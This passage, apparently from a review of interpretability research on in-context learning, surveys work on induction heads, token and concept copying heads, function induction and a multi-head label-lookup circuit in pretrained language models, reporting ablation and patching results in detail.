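It is less obvious why the induction head forms at all, since its parts are of little use separately. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) lists five computations that the two heads must get right together. A rough calculation by Gibson and colleagues suggested that, at the 1-Gen plateau, improving either head alone wouldn't reduce the loss. A more careful calculation found small advantages that the rough one had averaged away. For example, a random chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it was in two steps earlier, so attending to the previous state helps a little from the start. When they removed this advantage by resampling the second-to-last state, previous-state attention in a simplified model grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it, as their theory predicted.

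### Strategies that share parts

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) found that two strategies can help each other as well as compete. Each prompt in the study shows two labelled handwritten characters, then a third to label. One of the first two always belongs to the same class as the third, so the network can copy its label. Each of the 12,800 classes also keeps the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise the labels instead.

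Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in the prompt to test whether the network was copying labels from the prompt or recalling them from training. Early in training, the network answered with the swapped label, so it was copying the label next to the matching character. After longer training, it answered with the label it had learned for that class. But it did little better than chance when that label was missing from the prompt, so it wasn't relying on recall alone. It had learned a hybrid strategy that they call context-constrained in-weights learning, in which it uses memory to pick the query's label from those in the prompt, regardless of which character that label is next to.

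The network had two layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. The change of strategy took place almost entirely in the first layer, where heads that had attended to the previous token began to attend to their own position. The induction heads in the second layer changed little and became part of the hybrid strategy. When Singh and colleagues put the final second-layer weights into earlier snapshots of the network, all but the very earliest behaved as before. When they froze the first layer at some point in training, the network's behaviour also stopped changing.

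Because of this shared layer, copying is easier to learn when the hybrid strategy is also available. A new network got stuck on a plateau when trained on data with labels that changed from prompt to prompt, where only copying works. A network given the second layer from the end of the ordinary run learned quickly. A second layer from a network trained only on hybrid-strategy data also helped, if it was taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. But once the hybrid strategy had fully formed, copying no longer emerged.

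The circuits in this network are therefore hard to count. The same second-layer heads had high induction scores throughout, even though the network's answer to a prompt with swapped labels reversed, so induction scores alone would not reveal the change. The network kept copying when the matching character in the prompt was the same image as the query, instead of another drawing from its class. This change to the data also preserved copying in a 12-layer network with MLPs.

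The order in which circuits form can also depend on what the task requires. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, used three tasks, each of which gives 64 classes of item its own random labels. A prompt shows four labelled items from one task and asks for the label of a fifth. They left the query's own item out of the examples, so the network couldn't rely on copying and had to infer the task. Accuracy rose in three steps, and the attention in the two layers changed at each one:

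| Accuracy | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| 30–40% | Query attends to itself | Query attends to itself |
| About 75% | Query attends to the labels | Query attends to itself |
| 100% | Each label attends to its item | Query attends to the labels |

At the first step, the network ignores the examples and is right about a third of the time, as one would expect with three tasks. At the second, it uses the labels in the examples without checking which items they belong to. To explain how this can help, Minegishi and colleagues analysed a simpler version with two tasks in which no item or label occurs twice in a prompt. The query then has two candidate labels, one from each task. If one of them appears in the examples, it belongs to another item, so the other candidate must be right. With four examples and $K$ classes, this happens with probability

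$$p = 1-\binom{K-2}{4}\Big/\binom{K-1}{4} = \frac{4}{K-1}$$

With nine classes, that is half of all prompts. A network that guesses on the rest would be right 75 percent of the time without connecting any item to its label. Minegishi and colleagues link this circuit to the finding that examples with random answers still help language models.

The final circuit merges each item with its label, as the first half of an induction circuit does. But there is no match to copy, so the MLP at the end has to supply the answer from what the network has memorised. This circuit looks a lot like the one Gibson and colleagues traced for 2-Mem.

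With several heads per layer, different heads formed different circuits in parallel, and the steps in accuracy became much less visible, although the attention patterns still changed abruptly. This weakens one argument for induction heads in large models. Olsson and colleagues saw one bump in the training loss and no sign of another mechanism taking over, but new circuits can evidently form without causing a visible bump or step in such curves.

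Chance may also affect which circuit forms. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) studies attention-only transformers on a broad class of tasks that require finding relevant blocks of tokens in the prompt. It shows mathematically that a few interpretable quantities can describe how such a network learns. When several in-context circuits could solve a task, the random starting weights determined which one formed, and sharp boundaries separated the starting weights that led to different circuits.

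### Separate routes in pretrained models

None of these networks learned from ordinary text. In pretrained models, the clearest evidence for separate circuits comes from copying. Feucht and colleagues tested four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters to see whether the heads that copy single tokens also copy whole words. The word "waxwing", for example, consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". When the model is about to copy this word, a head that copies only the next token should make "w" more likely, while a head that copies the whole word should also make "ax", the token after it, more likely.

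They built prompts in which a list of random tokens and a word appeared twice, with the second copy cut off after the word's first token. They then replaced the first copy with other tokens, which spoiled the prompt, and patched in one head's output from the intact run at the position just before the word. The score for copying concepts is the average rise in the probability of the word's *second* token:

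$$\text{concept score}(h)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\Big[P(c_2\mid \text{spoiled, head } h \text{ restored})-P(c_2\mid\text{spoiled})\Big]$$

where $C$ is the set of words and $c_2$ the second token of word $c$. For the token score, they used random tokens instead of words and measured the rise for the very next token. The two scores picked out largely different heads. Token heads attended to the next token, while concept heads attended to the end of the next word, where models tend to store the meaning of a word that spans several tokens.

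To test the two groups of heads, Feucht and colleagues gave the models ten words and had them produce a parallel list of translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies. In Llama 2 7B, mean-ablating the concept heads reduced accuracy on translations, synonyms and antonyms but not on exact copying. When the token heads were mean-ablated instead, the model could no longer copy nonsense, but its performance on the other tasks stayed mostly intact. It could still copy English words after either ablation, presumably because each group can do this alone.

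With 32 token heads removed, the models began to paraphrase text they were supposed to copy. Llama 2 7B changed a sentence's word order and some of its wording but kept its meaning, and Llama 3 8B rewrote a short Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

The separation between token heads and concept heads isn't complete. Removing token heads gave less clear results in Pythia, and some heads in Llama 2 attended both to the next token and to the end of the next word. When every word was a single token, removing concept heads separated translation from exact copying less sharply. In OLMo 2, some of the top concept heads had copied tokens earlier in training, so concept heads may develop from token heads. Both types find an earlier position and copy what is there, so if match and copy is a single algorithm, Feucht and colleagues found two circuits for it, which differ in the unit they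 copy.

### Induction over functions

The same question comes up with a stranger task. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave six language models sums with answers that were all too high by one:

```
1+1=3
2+2=5
3+3=
```

A model that follows the examples should answer 7. The answer to the test sum never appeared among the examples, so copying couldn't produce it. All six models got better with more examples, and the strongest, Llama 3 8B and Phi-4, were nearly perfect with eight.

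Ye and colleagues traced the circuit in Gemma 2 9B with path patching, which replaces only the value passed between two chosen components. They compared runs on these prompts with runs on ordinary addition and found three groups of heads. By their account, the model first computes the ordinary sum, so at the equals sign of "1+1=" it predicts 2. The next token is 3, and previous-token heads record the difference at that token. At the last equals sign, a second group attends to the answers in the examples and writes "+1" into the residual stream. Heads in the last two layers then help combine this with the ordinary sum.

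Ye and colleagues call the second group function induction heads. With 16 examples, the model got 86 percent of the off-by-one sums right. When the researchers replaced the outputs of six of these heads with the same heads' outputs on ordinary addition, accuracy fell to zero and the model did ordinary addition perfectly. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect.

Each head contributes only part of the "+1". For a sum $x$, one head raises the logit of $x+1$, another lowers the logit of $x$, a third lowers the logit of $x-1$, and a fourth raises the logits of all digits above $x$. Three weaker heads also contribute, and the combined output of all nine implements the function.

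The six heads also matter for other tasks with a shift, such as adding two to every sum, moving multiple-choice answers along by one letter, and a simple letter cipher. They also affect addition in base 8, where 13 + 35 is 50 instead of 48, although the model applied its shift unreliably on this task. When both digits of the base-10 answer needed to change, it changed both 16 percent of the time and neither 68 percent. With the six heads ablated, it never changed either digit.

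One can read this as a new mechanism because it moves an operation instead of a token, and in Llama 2 7B none of its heads are among the function-vector heads, which are in earlier layers. Yet its heads attend like ordinary induction heads: at the last equals sign, they attend to whatever followed earlier equals signs. The difference is in what they copy. In an ordinary induction circuit, the previous-token head feeds the induction head's keys, whereas Ye and colleagues traced the connection through the values, which determine what the head passes on.

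They propose that ordinary induction is the simplest case of a more general procedure. Copying a token means inferring a constant function, one that gives the same output for any input, while off-by-one addition requires inferring $f(x)=x+1$. However, they studied only shifts, don't claim that the circuit handles functions in general, and acknowledge that it doesn't fully account for the model's behaviour. If every inferred function counted as induction, the hypothesis would be as hard to test as it is when matching is defined very loosely.

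### Whether toy tasks create the variety

All of the training studies used tasks that allowed more than one strategy. Singh and colleagues say that their task "was designed to be solvable by both" memory and context. Gibson and colleagues chose the simplest architecture known to show all four of their strategies. Minegishi and colleagues excluded copying, but when they used only one task and always included the query's item among the examples, their network formed an ordinary induction head. The number of circuits found therefore depends partly on how many strategies the researchers' setups allowed.

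But the circuits a network could learn don't determine which one it does learn. Singh and colleagues expected their network to end up with memorised labels, but it learned a hybrid. In the networks of Gibson and colleagues, either of two circuits could have generalised from pairs, and training produced the induction head. Gibson and colleagues also found the same four strategies after many changes to the architecture and the data, though a one-layer network never learned the two that use pairs.

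The evidence from pretrained models is harder to dismiss, because nobody designed their training data around two kinds of copying. The tests, however, were partly designed that way. Feucht and colleagues searched for one set of heads with whole words and for another with random tokens, so they were bound to end up with two lists. But they also found that the lists hardly overlap, and that removing one set damages translation while removing the other damages the copying of nonsense. Their search method did not guarantee either result.

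The toy results also give a reason to expect fewer circuits. In the networks of Gibson and colleagues, memorising lost its advantage as the number of chains grew, and above about 7,000 chains the induction head should remain permanently. Ordinary text surely contains more than 7,000 tasks, but large language models also have much more capacity to memorise them. In the minimal version of the 2-Mem circuit, the number of chains at which memorising lost its advantage rose roughly exponentially with the size of the pooled vector, up to about 100 numbers, and the residual stream of a large model has thousands.

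## The case for one circuit built from many heads

The small networks of Gibson and colleagues used a different circuit for each strategy. Gao and Gao studied one ability of pretrained models, labelling a sentence after seeing a few labelled examples, and argue that a single procedure explains it. The model stores every label together with the class of the sentence before it. When the model reaches the query, it looks for stored classes that match the query's and copies their labels. Most of these steps are spread across dozens of heads.

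### Label tokens as carriers of information

Earlier studies had found that a model collects information about each example at that example's label. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, prevented the label words in GPT2-XL and GPT-J from attending to the text before them. Doing this in the first five layers changed the models' answers considerably. Doing it in the last five layers, or to random other words, had little effect.

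Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, proposed a three-step outline. The model first encodes each sentence at the token just before its label, such as the colon in "Label:". Some heads then copy this encoding to the label token. Finally, other heads at the end of the prompt find the labels whose encodings resemble the query's and copy them. To test the outline, they cut the attention connections that each step needs, in every layer of Llama 3 8B. With four examples and nothing cut, the model's accuracy was 68.6 percent. The table gives the change in percentage points.

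| Connection cut | Change | Same number of random connections cut |
|---|---|---|
| Example sentence to the token before its label | −30.6 | −1.6 |
| Query sentence to the last token | −28.4 | −0.6 |
| Token before the label to the label | −3.4 | −0.2 |
| Labels to the last token | −10.2 | −0.1 |

The last two rows cover the induction part of the outline, and their losses are smaller than one would expect if everything depended on it. The loss is 17.9 points when the examples are left out altogether, so examples still help considerably when the last token can't read their labels. Cho and colleagues conclude that the three steps dominate but that other routes also contribute. For instance, the last token can read the predictions the model already formed at earlier colons.

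*Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) found that collecting information from the examples explains only part of Gemma 2 2B's performance. It traced routes through the model that recover at least 90 percent of that performance, and these routes differed between tasks. Some tasks also needed connections from one example to the next.

A rival account attributes the lookup to very few heads. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, gave LLaMA 7B and GPT-J four sentences labelled `foo` or `bar` and found six heads in each model that favour `foo` and six that favour `bar`. Zeroing the six heads that favour the correct label reduced average accuracy from 87.6 to 24.4 percent, while zeroing the six that favour the wrong label raised it to about 99 percent. So removing either group mostly shifted the model towards the other label. The correct label was also always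 the most recent one in these prompts, so a model could get every answer right by repeating it.

### Storing a class with each label

Gao and Gao worked mainly with Qwen3-4B and repeated many of their tests in SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. In most tests, they patched activations between two prompts that match token for token except in one place. They removed heads by mean ablation, compared the result with removing random heads from the same layers, and retested important groups of heads on new prompts.

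In the line "A gorgeous evening with old friends -> foo", the residual stream at `foo` comes to hold both the label and the class of the sentence, here a compliment. Gao and Gao call this position a slot. Later heads match on the class through their keys and copy the label through their values.

Two experiments separate the effect of the keys from that of the values. The first exchanged `foo` and `bar` throughout the prompt, which lowered Qwen's margin for the original answer by 7.18 nats. Patching only the value vectors at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 reproduced 86 percent of this drop. In the eight heads that read the slots most sharply, the values accounted for a change of −2.16 nats, while the keys raised the margin by 0.56 nats instead of lowering it.

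In the second experiment, they kept the labels but replaced one example's sentence with a sentence of the other class, so that `foo` might follow a complaint. With six examples, this lowered the margin by 2.87 nats. Patching the keys and values at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 accounted for 2.35 nats of the drop. In the eight sharpest heads, patching the keys lowered the margin by 0.55 nats, while patching the values raised it by 0.10. As a control, they substituted a different sentence of the same class and length, which changed the margin by only 0.08 nats. Changing the sentence's class in a similar way had a much smaller effect in the other two models, lowering the margin by 0.33 nats in SmolLM3 and 0.23 in Llama.

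About twenty "writer" heads in the middle layers add class information to the label token. They attend from the label back to the words of its sentence and add a vector in one direction for one class and in the opposite direction for the other. No single writer accounts for more than 5 percent of the effect in the patching tests, but the top twenty together account for 64 to 92 percent. Removing six named writers had no more effect than removing six random heads from the same layers, so the evidence for the direction they write is stronger than the evidence for any particular head's role.

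The writing also seems to happen over several layers. In SmolLM3, Gao and Gao added the class direction to the label tokens on prompts that the model couldn't learn by itself. Adding it all at one layer raised the margin by 0.37 nats, and spreading the same amount over four layers raised it by 0.56. When they doubled the amount, the single-layer effect fell to 0.20 and the spread-out effect rose to 0.69. They think each layer reshapes what the previous one wrote.

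### Matching the query and copying the label

The correct output at the arrow after the query "I would not go back to that place" depends on the query's class. In Qwen, two heads in layers 22 and 23 supply much of this information. Replacing the query with a sentence of the other class changes the margin by −1.33 nats. Patching only these two heads' outputs changes it by −0.53 nats, or 40 percent as much, while patching random pairs of heads from the same layers changes it by less than 0.05 nats.

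The direction the two heads write is almost at right angles to the direction the slots hold (cosine similarity 0.07), so the reading heads' query and key matrices have to translate between the two directions. The space these matrices respond to contains 64 percent of what the two heads write, compared with 4 percent for a random space of the same size.

About ninety heads in the upper layers, called readers, then attend to the slots whose class matches and copy their labels. Gao and Gao patched the outputs of twenty readers from a prompt with the classes flipped. When the labels were rare words such as `quil`, the patch accounted for −1.08 of a −1.80-nat difference. Twenty readers accounted for the whole difference in SmolLM3 and 45 percent of it in Llama. Patching sixteen random heads changed the margin by −0.11 in SmolLM3 and −0.16 in Llama.

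In Qwen, the readers contribute little of the final answer directly. On prompts with twelve examples, the average margin of 0.68 nats consists of 0.66 from heads in the last six layers, 0.14 from heads in layers 21 to 29, and −0.11 from late MLPs, with a small remainder. The last layers include "copiers", which turn the information the readers collected into logits. To measure this connection, Gao and Gao repeated the reader patch while holding the inputs of the late heads at their normal values. The effect shrank from −1.08 to −0.81 nats, and holding the late MLPs' inputs as well reduced it to −0.39. About a quarter of the readers' effect therefore goes through late heads, two fifths goes through late MLPs, and the rest goes directly to the logits.

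### A formula for the read

The readers put much of their spare attention on the first position in the prompt, which researchers call an attention sink. If every matching slot gets one score and every other slot gets another, the share of a reader's attention that goes to matching slots should be

$$\text{share}=\frac{k\,e^{L}}{k\,e^{L}+(N-k)+C}$$

Here $N$ is the number of slots, $k$ is the number that match, and $L$ is the score of a matching slot, on a scale where non-matching slots score 0. $C$ combines the sink and all other positions, since only their sum affects the result. Each head therefore has two constants to estimate, $L$ and $C$.

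The formula follows from the definition of softmax, but whether a head's constants stay the same from prompt to prompt is an empirical question. Suppose a head has $L=2$ and $C=20$. With twelve examples in two classes, six slots match and together get 63 percent of the head's attention. With six classes, only two match, and together they get 33 percent.

Gao and Gao fitted the constants on prompts with twelve examples and two, three, four or six classes. The formula came within 0.1 of the measured share for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama. With the same constants, it also predicted the share on prompts with only one slot per class, with a median error of 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama.

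The formula failed on prompts with eighteen examples. The median errors were 0.15 and 0.13, above the limit of 0.07 that Gao and Gao had set for success, and nearly all the individual errors were overestimates. The formula predicts that the head in the example will put about 70 percent of its attention on matching slots when nine of eighteen match, but in real heads this share barely changes with the number of matches. One reader in Qwen put 18 percent of its attention on six matching slots and 19 percent on nine. The sharpest readers also put about the same share on the sink, roughly 35 percent in Qwen, however many slots there were. The formula therefore works for prompts of a fixed length, and Gao and Gao don't know why heads divide a nearly constant amount of attention among however many slots match.

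### The signal that opens the read

Qwen doesn't always use the slots. It gives the right label about 20 percent of the time with one example per class, 60 to 80 percent with two, and 96 percent with six. A label that appears only once still works if other labels in the prompt repeat. The model seems to treat repetition as a sign that the prompt contains a pattern to follow.

To study this, Gao and Gao paired prompts that differ only in whether labels repeat. In one prompt, sentences about an omelette and pancakes are both labeled `foo`, and two enthusiastic reviews are both labeled `bar`. In the other, the sentence about pancakes is labeled `baz` and the second review is labeled `vex`. The query in both prompts is about a steak, and `foo` counts as correct.

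One direction in the residual stream at the final arrow separates prompts with repeated labels, which measure about +18 along it, from the others, which measure about −21. Sixteen heads in layers 1 to 9 supply part of the signal by attending from a label to earlier copies of it. Removing them lowered the +18 to about zero, while removing sixteen random heads changed it by less than one. Gao and Gao couldn't identify the source of the other half of the gap.

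They call this signal a gate because it shifts the readers' attention away from the sink. When they added it to prompts without repeated labels, the sink's score relative to the matching slots fell by 1.75, 3.25 and 3.65 nats in three strong readers. Adding a random direction of the same size changed this relative score by at most 0.2. The signal also increased the readers' preference for matching slots over other slots, but only by 0.34 to 0.48.

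The signal affects the model's answer partly through the twenty readers, but Gao and Gao estimate that this route accounts for only a quarter to a third of the effect. After removing the sixteen repeat-detecting heads, they added the signal to prompts without repeated labels, and the margin ended up 0.58 nats higher than in the intact model. When they then removed the signal from the readers' queries but left it everywhere else, the gain was still 0.43 nats. Removing a random direction from the queries had no effect.

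### Readers and brakes

When Gao and Gao removed twenty readers together and tested the model on new prompts, the margin fell by 0.74 nats (95 percent interval 0.55 to 0.95), which is about the size of the average margin itself. Removing twenty random heads raised the margin by 0.02 nats. Yet removing the most important reader alone lowered the margin by only 0.09 nats.

*In-Context Fixation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for heads that promote labels in few-shot classification. These heads are sufficient for the effect but not necessary, which suggests that the circuit is distributed.

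Another 24 heads in Qwen, which Gao and Gao call brakes, reduce the model's preference for the most recent label. Removing them raised the margin by 1.39 nats and made the model's preference for the right answer about three times as strong. Removing 24 random heads raised the margin by 0.22 nats. Like the cancellers that Wang found among function-vector heads, the brakes lower the margin of a model that is already right on average.

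The brakes may correct for the order of the examples. The readers attend more to later slots, with attention scores 0.5 to 0.85 nats higher for the last slot than for the first. Yu and Ananiadou had found a similar preference and reduced the resulting bias by 17 percent by removing position information from the heads they had identified. In Qwen, the brakes roughly offset this preference. Without them, the model is biased towards whichever label came last. With them, reordering twelve examples leaves the average margin unchanged, though it moves the margin by more than a nat on half of the prompts.

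### Why so many heads

Gao and Gao explain the number of heads by how little each one can write. A head's direct contribution $c_i$ to the margin can't exceed

$$|c_i|\le\frac{m_i\,\lVert W^{(i)}_{OV}\,\Delta v\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}{\rho}$$

Here $m_i$ is the head's attention to the labels, $\Delta v$ is the difference between the two labels' vectors, and $W^{(i)}_{OV}$ is the matrix that turns what the head reads into what it writes. The vector $w$ is the direction that raises one label's logit relative to the other's, and $\rho$ is the size of the final residual stream. If each head adds at most $\beta$ to the margin, a margin of $M$ needs at least $M/\beta$ heads.

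No head in Qwen directly contributed more than 0.2 nats to the margin, so the average margin of 0.68 nats on these prompts needs at least four heads. When the query switches class, the margin changes by 1.33 nats. This also needs at least four heads, because a single head can go from +0.2 to −0.2. Qwen uses far more than this minimum, with 14 heads accounting for half of the change and 46 for 80 percent.

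The bound also applies only to what a head writes directly to the logits, which in Qwen comes mostly from heads in the last six layers. It doesn't explain why about ninety heads read the slots, because later layers could in principle amplify the output of a few heads.

Gao and Gao tested whether strengthening the output of a few readers could make up for removing the rest. Doubling the output of three strong readers raised the margin by 0.40 nats with rare-word labels, compared with 0.04 for three random heads. Removing the other seventeen of the top twenty readers lowered the margin by 0.89. Multiplying the output of the remaining three by four reduced that loss only to 0.46, and multiplying it by eight made the loss worse. They infer that the other readers carry information that these three lack. That inference is hard to reconcile with their claim that output strength alone, not a lack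 of signal in single heads, forces the model to use so many. They leave open why training spread the reading across so many heads.

### What differs between the three models

Some features of this circuit would appear in any transformer that did the task this way. Attention has to go somewhere even when there is nothing to read, and a head can find information at a label token only through that token's keys. Gao and Gao separate these features from those that depend on training, such as which heads do each job and how strong the gate is. Finding the unavoidable features in all three models is therefore weaker evidence for the account than finding the training-dependent ones would be.

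Llama also has readers and brakes, although removing any one of the 288 heads in layers 16 to 27 changed the margin by no more than 0.12 nats. Removing the 24 strongest brakes together raised the margin by 1.90 nats, while removing random heads raised it by 0.12. Removing the 20 strongest readers lowered it by 0.56 nats, while removing random heads didn't change it. With six examples instead of twelve, removing the same readers had no detectable effect.

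Llama's gate is much weaker, and the model gives a label on 67 percent of prompts where no label repeats, compared with 10 percent for Qwen. When Gao and Gao removed the sixteen Llama heads with the highest scores on a generic induction test, the margin unexpectedly rose by about a nat, because other heads moved their attention from the sink to the slots. In Llama, the heads that a standard test identifies as induction heads therefore suppress this lookup. The readers that perform the lookup match on class, so a test with literal repeats can miss them.

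The evidence linking repeated labels to the gate is weaker outside Qwen. Removing the repeat-detecting heads shifted the gate signal in the expected direction in all three models, but in SmolLM3 it *raised* the margin by 0.90 nats. Gao and Gao consider the heads' effect on behaviour established only in Qwen, and suspect the heads also carry other information.

### Labels with meanings of their own

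Labels such as `foo` give the model no hint. Gao and Gao tested labels that do, using "animal" and "food" for sentences about animals and food, and then swapped the two words. In the swapped prompts, the label that fits the examples is the opposite of the one that fits the sentence's topic.

The correct answer here is the one that follows the examples. In Qwen, its average margin was 5.40 nats with the normal labels and 0.35 with the exchanged ones. Half the sum of these margins, 2.87, measures how strongly the model follows the examples, and half the difference, 2.52, measures how strongly it follows the words' meanings. The two effects were about equally strong in all three models.

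The part of the answer that depends on the labels' meaning is mostly computed outside the lookup circuit. Removing the MLPs outside the circuit worsened performance by 3.8 nats with ordinary labels but only 1.1 with invented ones. So even by Gao and Gao's account, one lookup procedure doesn't fully explain the answer when the labels are familiar.

Word labels also bring in more heads. A search on these prompts expanded the set for Qwen from 79 heads to 189. When the label is `foo`, many of the added heads attend to the same slots but contribute almost nothing, perhaps because more heads can move a familiar word to the output than an arbitrary token. Cho and colleagues had also found that the heads which pick out correct labels overlap only partly between datasets. Different heads may therefore carry out the same procedure on different tasks.

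### Larger models and instruction tuning

The exchanged labels come from an experiment in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei, Wei and colleagues, 2023). When the researchers flipped every label in the examples, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, scored against the original labels, fell from 90.3 to 22.5 percent, so the model mostly followed the flipped examples. Small models kept answering according to the labels' usual meaning. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override that meaning emerges as models get larger.

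Gao and Gao looked for a mechanism in four sizes of Qwen3. All figures in the table are in nats except the number of readers.

| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, exchanged labels | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| Part that follows the examples | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
| Part that follows meaning | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |
| Number of readers | 70 | 48 | 89 | 103 |
| Heads that hold down meaning, summed effect | 1.73 | 2.06 | 3.61 | 4.03 |

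Models of every size have readers, brakes and a working gate. As models get larger, the influence of the examples grows faster than the influence of meaning, and more heads suppress the meaning. A larger model can therefore start following swapped labels without any new parts.

This explanation is plausible, but four models from one family aren't enough to establish it. Gao and Gao also tested 288 heads in each of the two smaller models and 640 in each of the larger ones, so testing more heads could explain part of the jump between 1.7B and 4B in the last two rows. Size can't be the only factor. GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters didn't override meanings in the tests by Wei and colleagues, whereas Qwen3-8B does on average, though on different prompts.

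The gate's effect didn't increase steadily with model size. Adding its signal to prompts without repeated labels raised the margin by 1.75 nats at 0.6B, 0.95 at 1.7B and 1.11 at 8B. At 4B, the size that Gao and Gao studied most closely, it raised the margin by 0.25 nats with an interval that reached zero, and only doubling the signal had a clear effect.

Gao and Gao found that the same 189 heads that did the lookup in the base Qwen3-4B still did it after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The pull of the examples grew to 7.30 nats and that of meaning to 6.75, both about two and a half times as strong as before. Gao and Gao had expected only the pull of meaning to grow. Wei and colleagues had found that instruction tuning strengthens the use of meaning more than the use of examples, but in Qwen the ratio between the two hardly changed.

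### Building the circuit

Gao and Gao also set the weights of a three-layer, attention-only transformer by hand. Its first layer stores classes and detects repeated labels, the second pools the repeat signal, and the third reads the slots. On prompts with repeated labels, its margin was 0.83 nats, which fell to 0.39 without the repeat detector and to zero without the writers. With a cap on each reader's output, the margin rose from 0.16 with one reader to 2.53 with twenty. These parts are enough to do the task, but Gao and Gao designed the network to work this way, so the results don't show that training would produce the same circuit.

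A four-layer transformer with 3.4 million parameters was trained from scratch on "sentences" of three made-up words that shared one of eight classes. The labels changed with every prompt. The network learned to store classes at the label tokens and to read them from there. Patching one of these slots changed the answer by 7 to 11 nats. One or two heads were enough to read the classes, because a single head can write much more of the answer in such a small network. The number of heads that perform this lookup can therefore vary from one to ninety.

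No gate formed, however. Retrieving a label was always correct in this training data, so training did not favor suppressing retrieval. Gao and Gao then made the answer unpredictable whenever no label repeated. Four of five networks learned this version of the task, and all four developed a gate. Their margins were about 9 nats with repeated labels and 2 nats without.

Steering along the gate direction worked only partly. Of the four networks, it only closed the read in one, only opened it in another, did both in a third, and had no clear effect in the fourth. The experiment makes it plausible that pretrained models have a gate because copying labels from ordinary text would often be a mistake, but it doesn't show that pretraining produced the gate for this reason.

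### How far the account reaches

Gao and Gao limit their claims to tasks with short sentences, mostly two classes, one-token labels and up to twelve examples. They didn't study instructions, long answers or prompts that bind many classes at once. Their tests of model size go up to 8 billion parameters. The preprint doesn't cover how a model gets from "Egypt" to "Cairo", where the answer isn't among the labels.

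Several of their predictions failed, apart from the one about longer prompts. They expected that removing the seven heads that write most directly to the answer would worsen the model's predictions by 0.3 to 0.5 nats. The measured effect was 0.16 nats, with an interval that included zero. They also expected fine-tuning on prompts with many examples to strengthen the brakes, since a preference for recent labels does more harm in those prompts. But the brakes were about as strong as after fine-tuning on short prompts, and both kinds of fine-tuning made the model depend on its readers about three times as much.

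Within these limits, Gao and Gao describe in-context learning as retrieval, which implies that a model can learn only distinctions it already represents. The models never learned to label words by their third letter or numbers by rules about their digits, however many examples they were given, and the researchers couldn't find a linear representation of these classes at the arrow. When they manually wrote a class direction into the slots and the query, accuracy on one such set of prompts rose from 50 to 71 percent, while random directions had little effect. The rest of the lookup could evidently use a class once it was supplied.

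## Which heads few-shot performance depends on

Two removal studies reach nearly opposite conclusions about induction heads. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) removed about ten of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B, and its accuracy on a simple letter pattern fell from 91.3 to 59.7 percent, where guessing would give 50. Yin and Steinhardt found that in models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as much harm as removing random heads, as long as the strongest function vector (FV) heads were kept. The two studies removed different heads and used different tasks, and both differences matter when comparing their results.

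### How many heads a model needs at all

An earlier study asked how much of a large model can go before it gets worse at its tasks. Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, used OPT-66B, which has 66 billion parameters and 4,608 heads, and 14 tasks such as question answering and commonsense reasoning. They ranked the heads by

$$\text{importance}(h)=\mathbb{E}\,\Big|\,a_h\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_h}\Big|$$

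where $a_h$ is the head's output and $L$ the loss on the correct answer. The product approximates how much the loss would change if the head's output shrank to zero. They then set heads to zero, starting with the least important, 10 percent at a time. Average accuracy hardly changed until about 70 percent of the heads were gone, whether the prompt had no examples, one or five. The important heads were mostly in the middle layers, and different tasks had many of them in common.

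Bansal and colleagues also measured how well each head performs matching and copying on repeated random tokens. A small set of heads did both well, and some of these were also among the important heads. This suggests that induction heads contribute, but as Crosbie and Shutova point out, the overlap doesn't directly test how much. The 30 percent of heads that the model needs still amount to nearly 1,400 heads. The importance formula also takes an absolute value, so a head that works strongly against the correct answer ranks as high as one that supports it just as strongly.

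### Removing the top induction heads

Crosbie and Shutova ranked heads by how strongly they match prefixes on random tokens, and removed the top 1 or 3 percent from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. For comparison, they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers. In the letter tasks, a sequence with a pattern, such as `X H X H`, is labeled `Foo`, and a random one, such as `Z E W F`, is labeled `Bar`. In the word tasks, the label depends on the categories of two words. "Grape shark" and "fig panda" are `Foo` because a fruit comes before an animal, while "couch soldier" is `Bar`. In the two-class word tasks, for the query "mango shark", no example began with "mango", so the model couldn't rely on matching that word.

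The table gives accuracy in percent. Guessing would give 50 percent with two classes and 25 percent with four.

| Model and task | Examples | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% | Top 3% removed | Random 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, repeated letters | 10 | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama, word pairs, two classes | 5 | 83.1 | 72.1 | 82.1 | 51.6 | 78.8 |
| Llama, word pairs, two classes | 10 | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
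| Llama, word pairs, four classes | 20 | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2, repeated letters | 10 | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2, word pairs, four classes | 20 | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

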